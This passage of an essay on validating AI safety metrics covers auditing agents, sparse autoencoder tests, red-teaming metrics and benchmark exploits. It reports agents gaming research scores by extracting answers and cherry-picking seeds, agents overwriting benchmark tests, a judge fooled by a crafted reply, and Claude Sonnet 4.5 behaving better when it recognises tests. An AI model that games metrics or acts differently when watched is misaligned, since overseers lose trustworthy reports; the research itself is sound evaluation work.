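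When Anthropic built its first agents, it had only one suitable model for the hidden-objective game, so it used that model both to improve the investigator agent and to test it. This reuse is especially risky in auditing because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis, and a researcher who knows the answer can easily word the agent's instructions to point towards it. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours, so the other eight played no part in the tuning. The lie-detector team could do the same by asking a colleague to train a few models with concealed behaviours and keep the details secret until the final test.

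Anthropic had only one such model because building it took so much work. Marks estimates that it took one person 8 to 12 months full-time, with about 30% of that spent getting the document-based training to work. He guesses that another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months. That is still a lot for a small team, but Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training data.

Marks suggests testing methods on natural flaws by using released models and treating the problems found since release as the answer key. An auditing agent could examine Claude Sonnet 3.7, which exploited loopholes in coding tasks, or the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. This removes the worry about artificial flaws, but the answer key contains only the problems that somebody noticed, so a flaw that both the users and the agent missed would not count against the agent. The agent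 might also have read about the famous cases during training. Planted and natural cases have different weaknesses, so a team learns more from using both.

### Sparse autoencoders and their score

Downstream tasks changed how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind saw sparse autoencoders, the tool whose score it had spent months improving.

A language model's internal activity at a given point is a long list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries, and a single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many more patterns, often tens of thousands, and approximates each list x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

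x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern from the dictionary, usually called a feature, and nearly all the weights z are zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the approximation, with a penalty for using too many features. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one recognizable concept, and early autoencoders did find features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal language.

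Developers compared designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, meaning how far the approximation was from the original when limited to a set number of features. Zero error with a handful of features would have been a wonderful result, but real designs were nowhere near that, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would allow researchers to do. Developers also couldn't compare the features with the concepts a model really uses, because no list of those concepts existed.

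In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the usual score, variance explained, on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. The four leading designs they trained on this data each explained about 71% of the variance, even though one had recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7% to 9%.

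The designs had learned mainly the most common features. Missing a feature that is active once in 10,000 examples adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to make an autoencoder learn it. This is worrying for alignment work, where the most important concepts may be rare.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or nearly random. These constrained autoencoders scored close to normal ones on several standard tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily features can be explained and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well a few features identify a concept. One constrained design let features move some distance from their random starting points, so it could still learn to some extent. Even so, the small gaps suggest that a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found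 the concepts a model uses.

### The tests on probing and unlearning

Google DeepMind had already changed course because of downstream tasks before these planted-case results came out. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there reported that they had looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals.

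The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detector hadn't seen in training. They compared ordinary linear probes, which use all of a model's activity at one point, with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the second kind to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous prompt in capitals.

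The ordinary probe scored an almost perfect 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders were also discarding useful information. An ordinary probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction lost 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

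In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a wider comparison on 113 classification tasks. They included conditions in which autoencoders should have an advantage, such as very little training data or many wrong labels. Autoencoder probes beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the tasks. In one failure, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English didn't respond to the French translation at all.

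*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* compares eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had lower reconstruction error, but their slight gain in probing performance was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

Another test concerned unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, so that lucky guesses wouldn't count as knowledge. Whenever one of the autoencoder's biology features became active, they set it to a large negative value. This removed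 about as much knowledge as an existing method that retrains the model, but it did more damage to unrelated subjects such as history and geography, and less on ordinary web text. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) argues for a different procedure and stresses that people can read the features it uses and select them without task-specific data.

Autoencoders did help find faults in data. Google DeepMind's researchers noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, which the team might otherwise have missed. The team corrected the data before running the comparison. This also helped the ordinary probes, so the results slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find similar faults, but they could usually find them with simpler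 methods too.

The Google DeepMind team then reduced its research on improving autoencoders. The probing results alone would not have persuaded the team, but other groups had reported similar disappointments, and the team thought a major advance should not need so much searching to find a task where it outperforms other methods. The team kept autoencoders as one of its tools and still expected them to help explore puzzling behaviour. It recommended that researchers who continued to work on them put much less effort into the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

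### What the decision proves about downstream tasks

This is one of the clearest cases of a team changing its work because it found that its metric was uninformative. The team made a prediction, and a test contradicted it. But the claim that downstream tasks would have saved months of work is the team's judgement in hindsight. No comparable team worked on autoencoders with such tasks from the start, so nobody knows how much sooner the team would have changed course with them, or whether it would have given up on something valuable.

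The negative results are also less independent than they appear, because some of the studies share authors. Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped write both probing studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the Google DeepMind study. These researchers had put a lot of work into autoencoders, so they had little reason to want a negative result, but they may have had similar ideas about which tasks were fair.

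Results on a downstream task can also be hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give several possible reasons for theirs. The autoencoders might have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do worse. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that probing is still a proxy for usefulness.

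Results from 2026 are somewhat more favourable to autoencoders. They had done worse than simple alternatives on an earlier benchmark of steering (changing a model's internal activity to make it write about a chosen concept). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled forum posts to choose and name the features, and came close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark. Asking the model to mention the concept still worked better. Their result suggests that the earlier test partly measured the quality of the feature labels, which language models had generated. Their method also loses some of the appeal of autoencoders, which was that they could find concepts without labelled examples.

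The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beats earlier ones at probing on SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, but it improved only marginally on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Auditing results are also mixed. Anthropic found interpretability tools important in the original hidden-objective game, but in *AuditBench* autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They raised detection of one behaviour from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, and several other tools did even better.

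The evidence against reconstruction error as a metric is therefore stronger than the evidence against autoencoders themselves. Results from planted features and from eight successive designs both indicate that reconstruction error is a poor guide to what an autoencoder is good for. An autoencoder's usefulness depends on the task, so testing on a few unsuitable tasks could make a useful tool look worthless.

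It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and trust a promising result too readily. Kantamneni and Engels write that such results repeatedly misled them until they looked for a stronger alternative. Autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of tasks when they could use every word of a prompt and ordinary probes could use only the last, but on 8.7% once both could use every word. A team that relies on a downstream task should put as much effort into the simple method as into its own, and should try more than one task before abandoning a line of research.

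## Searching for ways a metric can mislead

Planted cases and downstream tasks reveal faults only in situations that somebody has thought to set up. To find other faults, a team can red-team its metric by deliberately searching for cases where the score doesn't track progress toward the aim. Sometimes the score improves but the team gets no closer to its aim, as when a lie detector learns to react to the prompt rather than to lying. A team may also drop a good method because its score fell, even though the method made real progress that the metric didn't capture.

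AI companies red-team their models (try to make them misbehave) more often than they red-team their metrics. If a tester gets a chatbot to lie to a customer, the chatbot has a fault, and if the company's honesty benchmark then gives that lie full marks, the benchmark has a fault too. A model that refuses every request would survive most red-teaming, but it is one of the first things to try on a safety benchmark, to check whether an unhelpful model can get a high score.

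### Five steps, applied to a lie detector

Google DeepMind's example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions is a good one to practise on. Suppose the detector reads the reasoning a model writes before its reply, and flags the reply if it finds a sentence like "I should lie now". In a test set of 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest replies, it flags the 950 lies that follow an admission, along with 50 honest replies that happen to follow similar wording. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.95.

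The team starts by spending an afternoon running trivial systems that ought to score badly. A detector that flags everything gets 0.5 by definition, so a plain search for words such as "lie", "mislead" and "pretend" is more useful here. If the word search scores 0.94, a system can do well on this test by detecting only vocabulary.

Next, someone builds a system that scores as well as possible while plainly lacking the property. One example is a lie detector that receives only the user's prompt, not the model's reply. Without the reply, it can't detect whether the model lied, so any score well above 0.5 means that the labels can be predicted from the prompts alone, as they could in the invented team's original test set.

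The third step is to change the distribution of test cases. The team could collect lies from a model that seldom writes out its plans. If only 10% of these lies come with an admission, the detector catches just that 10% while still passing 95% of the honest replies, so its balanced accuracy falls to 0.525. The team should also add honest replies full of suspicious words, such as summaries of spy novels, to see how many false alarms they cause.

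The team also reads individual cases, starting with those the detector flagged most confidently. After twenty replies that all contain the same few phrases, a reader will guess that the detector relies on those phrases. The team can do this reading before any of the other steps, and it often suggests which system to build or which cases to change.

Finally, people who did not design the metric try to break it. The designers have spent months thinking about the lies they collected, so they may not think of any others. A colleague who gets a small reward for each lie the detector misses isn't fixed on those examples.

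The same steps can uncover progress that the score doesn't reflect. Suppose a new detector catches 85% of lies that come with an admission and 80% of silent ones, and passes 95% of honest replies. It scores 0.90 on the original test, so a team that keeps only the highest scorer each week would discard it. But on the test with mostly silent lies, it scores 0.88, while the detector the team kept scores 0.525. The team can look for such errors by testing a system that everyone agrees has the property and checking that it scores near the top.

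### Benchmarks that an empty reply could pass

A benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can rank a trivial system above a capable one. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from airline customers. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the agent can't properly do, such as change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking records end up unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks and so scored 38% overall, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

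The empty agent can't complete a task that requires a change, so it isn't better in any useful sense. Reporting results for the possible and impossible tasks separately would make this obvious. Alignment tests are especially prone to this problem, because a model often passes by not doing something. A model that produced only blank text would never blackmail anyone, so a blackmail test should also record whether the model did any of the ordinary work in the scenario.

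Zhu and colleagues found other large errors:

- On SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the benchmark's own tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.
- KernelBench checked agents' code on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data. It overestimated how often the code was correct by about 31 percentage points.
- On OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of the 46 tasks in one section. The score for a leading agent was 28 points too low there.

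The OSWorld fault hid real ability, and looking only for undeserved successes would not have revealed it.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it, and seven had scoring that could misjudge the outcome. The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. They noticed one fault when agents kept succeeding at a particular attack in trial runs, and the attack turned out to have a shortcut. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement, so the faults were real, but nobody tested whether equally careful people would have found them without the checklist.

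A metric that gives trivial systems low scores may still fail when someone searches hard for ways to exploit it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues attacked AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. They submitted "null models", programs that give the same reply to every instruction. Replies containing self-praise or a request to choose them won less than 1% of the time, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that the judge was reliable.

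Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. This reply won 76.8% of the time, and 86.5% after an automated search for better wording. The best verified real model had won 57.5%. They developed the reply without using the benchmark's 805 instructions, so keeping those instructions secret would not have stopped them.

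The benchmark corrects these win rates for length because judges tend to favour long replies. The constant reply was short, so the correction raised its win rate, which was only 76.9% without it. Fixing one flaw in a metric can make another worse, so a team should repeat its search after every fix.

### AI agents that exploit a research metric

AI agents now do alignment research by trying hundreds of methods and keeping whatever raises the score, and such a search can find a loophole without anyone intending to cheat. The null models are therefore a warning for honest teams too. In 2024 it was reasonable to see them mainly as a warning about cheats, because no honest team would submit a model that ignores its users.

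Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The metric, called performance gap recovered, is

(accuracy of the method − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy of the weak model).

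If the weak model gets 60% right, a strong model trained on true labels gets 80%, and a new method gets 75%, the method scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, but they also found ways to raise the score that had little to do with weak supervision. On maths problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They trained models with many random seeds and kept those that happened to score best. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

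None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the tests. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. Testing on a different distribution did not reliably help either, because some shortcuts on maths and programming worked just as well on the harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside. A new distribution exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, so a team needs some idea of what it is looking for.

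Cheating alone doesn't explain the 0.97. Wen and colleagues chose the chat data because it was harder to exploit, and the best method also worked on the maths and programming data. Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78 on the chat data, transferred less well. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it badly, so the method may still be useful, but its score on small models was a poor guide to its effect on a large one.

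A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a metric that was harder to exploit. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. For each fault, they had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept a further benchmark entirely hidden from them.

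For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved performance on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, their results did not generalize. This is some of the most direct evidence in alignment research that a metric that combines several different tests is harder to game.

Chen and colleagues also had a model look for cheating in all 1,601 attempts, and it confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. If a lie detector's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 20 runs will on average score about 0.019 above a typical one, even though the detector hasn't improved. In the experiment, only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

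### Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero

A metric can also mislead because the model recognizes the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which Anthropic published with the model, reports a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour across 100 invented scenarios. In each, the model had a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting files that would incriminate it. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them.

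Two observations made the researchers suspicious. As training went on, the model said increasingly often that it seemed to be in a test, and by the end it did so in over 80% of these scenarios. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers also found that features related to fake or fictional content were among the internal features that had grown most on tests of misalignment. They also knew that models rarely misbehave once they have said they are in a test.

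Scoring only the replies that didn't mention a test, the easiest remedy, would have left fewer than 20 of the 100 scenarios, and the model might have recognized some of those as tests without saying so.

The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent tests, fiction or fakery, and suppressed 14 of them, one at a time. Each time, the model mentioned tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some patterns, rose to between 1% and 5% for others, and reached 8–9% at most. When the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen patterns as a check, the model never misbehaved, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the increase.

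The result is good evidence that the 0% depended partly on the model treating the scenarios as tests. But the 8% is roughly the highest of 14 results, all from artificial scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. It is also imprecise, since a rate of 8 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%.

The researchers couldn't fully rule out other explanations. The suppressed patterns might have represented ethical behaviour as well as tests, although nothing in their apparent meaning suggested it. Suppression might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for models that misbehave in such scenarios. The result also doesn't show that the model was trying to fool anyone, because recognizing a test may just remind it of its principles.

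Other tests gave different results. When the researchers suppressed the same kinds of patterns in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, where Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned a test only 10% of the time, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explains some but not all of the model's improvement. The commentator Zvi reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, because the model had also improved in situations it could not have told apart from ordinary use.

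Another weakness of the original 100 scenarios is that they closely resemble ones Anthropic had used to train the model, so it may have learned to behave well in such scenarios without improving as much elsewhere. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests can't show whether this happened, but testing it on new kinds of scenarios could.

### When to search, and who should do it

Google DeepMind advises researchers to red-team proxy tasks regularly. In June 2026, the reviewer who warned that Goodhart's law still applies to these tasks objected that Google DeepMind doesn't say when or how to do this, or who should. Google DeepMind also doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task had silently stopped tracking its goal, which the reviewer considers the main open problem. The five steps explain how to red-team a task. For the other questions, a team could try fixed triggers, outside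 reviewers, and a named person with the authority to retire the metric. These suggestions are based on reasoning from particular incidents, because neither Google DeepMind nor the reviewer reports trying them.

Fixed triggers are events that start a search whether or not anyone feels suspicious. A team could begin one when:

- the score gets close to its best possible value;
- the score has risen by a set amount since the last search;
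- someone starts to use the metric for selecting or training models;
- a new generation of models takes the test;
- a model mentions the test in more than a set share of its replies.

Anthropic's 0% would have set off the first trigger, and a count of how often the model mentioned tests could have set off the last trigger earlier. The hypothetical lie detector is a harder case because its score rose from 0.80 to 0.95 in small weekly steps. A trigger based on weekly gains would have missed this rise, but one that started a search whenever the score had gained 0.05 since the last search would have led to three searches in six months.

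Triggers based on the score can't detect silent drift if the score looks normal, so the team can watch the measure it left out of its weekly selection of detectors. If the main score has risen by 0.15 and the reserved measure by only 0.01, something is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues could make this comparison because they also audited their models in open-ended conversations, which played no part in choosing the methods. The audit results improved as the benchmark scores rose, as one would hope. However, if both measures have the same fault, no trigger will fire, so scheduled reviews are still necessary.

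Outside reviewers help because designers are bad at predicting how their own metric will fail. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to exploit, and the agents still surprised them. Their experiment also suggests that a team could find exploits fairly cheaply by telling AI agents to raise the score on its metric by any means, then reading what they did. The run of nine agents cost about $18,000, and a small team could learn a lot from a much shorter one.

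AI reviewers may miss the same things as the AI researchers they check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents with shared weights and training data produce more correlated research than people do, and that people will find the agents' errors harder to spot. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to confirm the cases of cheating, so the true rate could be higher than 2.4%. A model from another company would be a better check, and so would a person reading a random sample of the attempts the monitor passed.

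Outsiders will also find counterexamples that don't matter. A reply crafted to confuse a judge model is a serious problem for a public leaderboard or a metric that agents are trying to raise, but it matters less to a team that only compares a few ordinary models of its own. For each counterexample, the team should ask whether its own work could produce something similar, and whether that would change the decision based on the score.

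Somebody then has to act on the findings. If the whole team shares this responsibility, they can easily agree that the metric is flawed but keep using it, since replacing it would take weeks and make old results hard to compare with new ones. A named person with the authority to retire the metric can stop the team from using it as evidence for a decision.

In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results from tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test. Because the suite consisted of many variants of just three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model recognized the other variants as tests too, and didn't trust the results to reflect what it would do in a real situation.

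The authority to retire a metric could also be used to hide bad news. A company whose model did badly on a safety test could retire the test and call this scientific caution. If it also withheld the results, outsiders couldn't judge whether the decision was fair. It would be safer to publish the score with the reasons for distrusting it, and to write down the grounds for retiring a metric before the results are in. In the lie-detector team, the manager who wants to stop the transcript checks would save money if the detector passed, so it would be better to give the authority to whoever has to answer for undetected lies. Until that person accepts a replacement metric, staff would keep reading the random sample of transcripts.

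## Returning on a schedule to the concept being measured

People who search for faults in a metric usually take its definition for granted. If the lie-detector team defines deception as saying something false, its red-teamers will look for false statements that the detector misses. They may never ask whether a model can deceive people by telling the truth. The last of the six practices is to schedule dates for the team to check whether the metric's definition still captures what the aim requires.

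### What data cannot decide

Suppose an AI agent runs only the three software tests it expects to pass, then reports, "All the tests I ran passed." The report is true, but it leaves the user with a false belief about the software. The team couldn't work out whether to count such reports as deception by collecting 10,000 of them, measuring how often the detector flags them and correlating the results with every other score it has.

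To decide that, the team has to think about why it wanted to detect deception. A company that fears strategic deception has as much reason to worry about this report as about an outright lie, so a definition that leaves the report out is too narrow. Philosophers call this conceptual analysis, which tests a definition against particular cases and the purpose the concept serves.

Alexandrova and Haybron argue in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016) that researchers who measure well-being tend to avoid re-examining the concept itself. Some well-being questionnaires ask people to judge their lives as a whole, and others ask how they have been feeling. Life judgements correlate more with income and material prosperity, while reported feelings correlate more with whether people felt respected, had friends to count on and chose how to spend their time. Both patterns look reasonable, so both kinds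 of questionnaire can pass the usual checks. Some researchers prefer life judgements because they respond more to income and good government. But if well-being consists mainly of pleasant feelings, a weak link with income might be a discovery about well-being rather than a fault in the questionnaire.

Their other example is PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. It asks whether people feel "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. Its designers began with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of related answers, to shorten it to the point where adding more words made little difference to the results. This method didn't require them to ask which feelings matter most to a good life.

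Alexandrova and Haybron accept the theory of construct validation, which requires a measure to fit everything known about the concept. They object that in practice researchers check the statistics and neglect the rest of what is known. They also warn that a wide range of correlations can count as "plausible". The lie-detector team could have the same problem, because correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 between deception and factual error would both look plausible.

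Alexandrova and Haybron propose that validation papers also discuss normative validity, which is whether a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. This discussion won't always produce an answer, since philosophers disagree about well-being too. Alexandrova and Haybron illustrate the problem with well-known questionnaires but don't estimate how common it is.

### How measurements can change a concept

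Data can show that a definition needs attention, though they can't settle what it should be. Wallach and colleagues describe how to use a surprising result this way. Suppose demeaning text is known to be a common cause of complaints about a chatbot, but a new measure of demeaning text shows no link with complaints. Either the definition or the instrument could be at fault. The team can build a second instrument from the same definition, such as a trained classifier in place of human annotators. If the classifier's scores show the link, the problem was probably in the first instrument. If they don't, the definition becomes a more likely source of the problem, and the team might find that it left out common slurs.

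Revising a definition in light of measurements that depend on it sounds circular. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, found the same circularity when he asked how anyone first knew that thermometers were correct. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you need to know the true temperature, and for that you need a thermometer you already trust. A good theory of heat would help, but nobody could develop one without thermometers.

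In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang answers that scientists start from something they know to be imperfect and use what they learn to correct it, a process he calls epistemic iteration. People began with the feeling of warm and cold. They took the liquid in a glass tube seriously as a measure because it rose when things felt warmer. Then they found cases where the two didn't match. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the tube gives a single reading. Scientists came to trust the tube over the feeling they had first used to check it, and to treat temperature as a property of the water instead of a feeling.

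A team studying deception can work in the same way, starting with a rough definition, building a measure and revisiting the definition when results are odd. But people came to trust the tube partly because it was consistent, and a lie detector that reacts only to the prompt is consistent too. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, sets a stricter standard, that methods resting on different theories should agree. Early in the 20th century, physicists estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance by watching tiny grains jiggle in a fluid, and made a separate estimate using the charge of the electron. The results were similar, even though the jiggling was the evidence in the first experiment and a source of noise in the second.

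Chang doubts that progress in measurement shows a closer match with reality, whereas Isaac thinks agreement among different measures reveals a stable feature of the world. A revised definition deserves more confidence if several different kinds of measure support it, and a safety team can accept this without taking sides. However, Isaac's argument only covers scales on which the distances between values are meaningful, and few deception scores would qualify.

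Chang acknowledges that epistemic iteration also lacks a rule for getting from one stage to the next, whereas a mathematician who improves an estimate by iteration applies the same rule at every step. Scientists sometimes reach a dead end, as alchemists did, and have to start again from somewhere else.

### When revision loses the aim

Psychiatrists have tried to apply Chang's idea to their diagnoses, and their experience suggests that repeated revision can itself cause drift.

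Kendler (2009), in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*, traces how certain hallucinations, such as voices that comment on the person's actions, came into the standard American criteria for schizophrenia. German psychiatrists in Heidelberg had emphasized them in the 1930s. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, was Jewish and fled to London, where he influenced the British researchers who later built the symptoms into a diagnostic interview. The American psychiatrist Robert Spitzer was drafting criteria for a study of depression and wanted something more specific than "hallucinations". He was impressed that interviewers could assess these symptoms reliably, so he and his colleagues adopted them. Reliability was a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that these symptoms are central to the illness.

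Kendler asks readers to imagine rewinding history 10,000 years and rerunning it a thousand times. He expects that chemists would arrive at the periodic table almost every time, but he is much less sure that psychiatrists would arrive at schizophrenia or major depression. The lie-detector team could similarly ask whether, if it started today with no existing test set, it would still define a lie as a wrong answer given under orders to deceive. It probably chose that definition because prompted lies were easy to collect.

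Kendler nevertheless argues that if psychiatrists can agree on a stable theoretical approach, and if every revision improves the classification, they will eventually succeed wherever they started. The second condition is hard to meet, and even constant improvement doesn't guarantee a good result. If a measure's validity rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.675, with each gain half the size of the last, it keeps improving but never reaches 0.70. When psychiatrists raised a similar worry with Chang, that they might settle on a stable but second-best classification, he replied that stability has some value and that there may be several good ways to classify. His answer is less reassuring for a safety team, because a stable definition of deception might leave out the most dangerous kind.

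*AI ethics in computational psychiatry* (Wiese and Friston, 2022) contrasts measuring temperature with measuring mental illness. Scientists didn't build thermometers to explain what heat feels like, so they lost nothing they wanted when they stopped relying on the feeling. But psychiatrists are supposed to help with what patients experience. If brain scans and behavioural tests gradually replace patients' reports because they are more reliable, diagnosis could become more precise while missing part of the illness.

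Wiese and Friston describe AF, a young man diagnosed with schizophrenia. After treatment he had no obvious behavioural symptoms, but he told researchers that he couldn't feel time and was "like blind to time". Judged by behaviour alone, his treatment would have counted as a success. Wiese and Friston admit that their worry about the future of psychiatry is partly speculative. They also quote a warning from the psychiatrist George Engel. He accepted that researchers may leave something out for practical reasons, but feared that they would come to exclude it permanently, and that this was more likely the better the narrow approach worked.

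The lie-detector team is in a similar position. False statements are easier to label than misleading truths, and as the detector gets better at catching false statements, everyone has a reason to stop thinking about misleading truths. The team therefore needs to begin each review by returning to its original aim.

### A review session for the lie-detector team

The team might hold its first review when the score reaches 0.95. It would set aside two hours and invite a colleague from another project and the person accountable for undetected lies. Like the triggers for red-teaming, the session described below is based on reasoning and has not been tested.

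Everyone begins by writing down, alone, why the company wants to detect deception, without using the words "detector", "score" or "accuracy". One person writes, "To know when a model is lying to us." Another writes, "To find out in time if a model is working against us." The second aim covers much more than lies. The team may have disagreed about this for months without noticing, because everyone agreed that a score of 0.95 was better than 0.80.

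Next, the team sorts hard cases. Before the meeting, someone picks about a dozen from real transcripts, favouring cases where the team's measures disagree, cases that bothered the staff who read the random sample, and cases of behaviour that no model showed six months ago. Each person decides alone whether a good detector should catch each case. Nobody sees the detector's output, since that would tempt people to defend the detector.

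They then compare their answers with their written target statement, which claims that the detector can tell when a model denies something it knows.

| Case | What the written statement implies | How people sorted it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent says it ran tests that it never ran | Deception | Catch |
| An agent runs only the tests it expects to pass and truthfully reports that they passed | Outside the claim, because the agent says nothing false | Catch |
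| A model gives a wrong date that it also gives whenever anyone else asks | Excluded as an honest mistake | Ignore |
| A model playing a spy in a story denies being a spy | Excluded as fiction | Ignore |
| A model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills | Unclear, because a wrong answer may or may not be a denial | Split |

The agent that chose its tests shows a gap between the definition and the aim. The model that does badly on purpose shows that "denies" is vague, and the team has to decide what the word means before two annotators interpret it differently. The definition handles the agent that never ran its tests, but the team should check whether the test set contains similar cases. If the statement covers a case that the test set omits or labels honest, the instrument needs repair.

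The team also asks whether it is using the metric for something new. Wallach and colleagues insist that people recheck validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. A team that validated its detector on chatbot conversations can't assume that the result holds for agents that write software.

Finally, the team decides whether to keep, revise or retire the metric. It can keep the metric if how people sorted the cases mostly matched the statement and no sign of failure has appeared. It should revise the metric if it can identify the gap and collect cases to fill it. It should retire the metric if the score fails on the cases that matter most and nobody knows how to repair it.

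Researchers can retire a metric and keep studying the concept it was meant to measure. Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests – the case of implicit social cognition*, makes this point about the Implicit Association Test. The test compares how quickly people sort words under different pairings, for example whether they classify the name "Emily" as female more easily when "female" appears alongside "family" than alongside "career". Its scores seem to predict behaviour poorly, and critics have often assumed that the idea of implicit bias must be abandoned too. Feest argues that the idea may still deserve research, because psychologists usually start with a rough concept and improve the concept and the test together. She accepts that researchers sometimes discard the concept as well. It may also turn out to be what she calls "lumpy", covering two or more separate phenomena.

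In this example, "deception" seems to cover different things, including false statements and misleading truths. The team keeps the 0.95 but relabels it as a score for false statements, and starts a separate score for misleading truths. Staff keep reading the random sample of transcripts. Someone records the date of the decision, the reasons for it and the names of anyone who disagreed.

### Time limits and fixed dates

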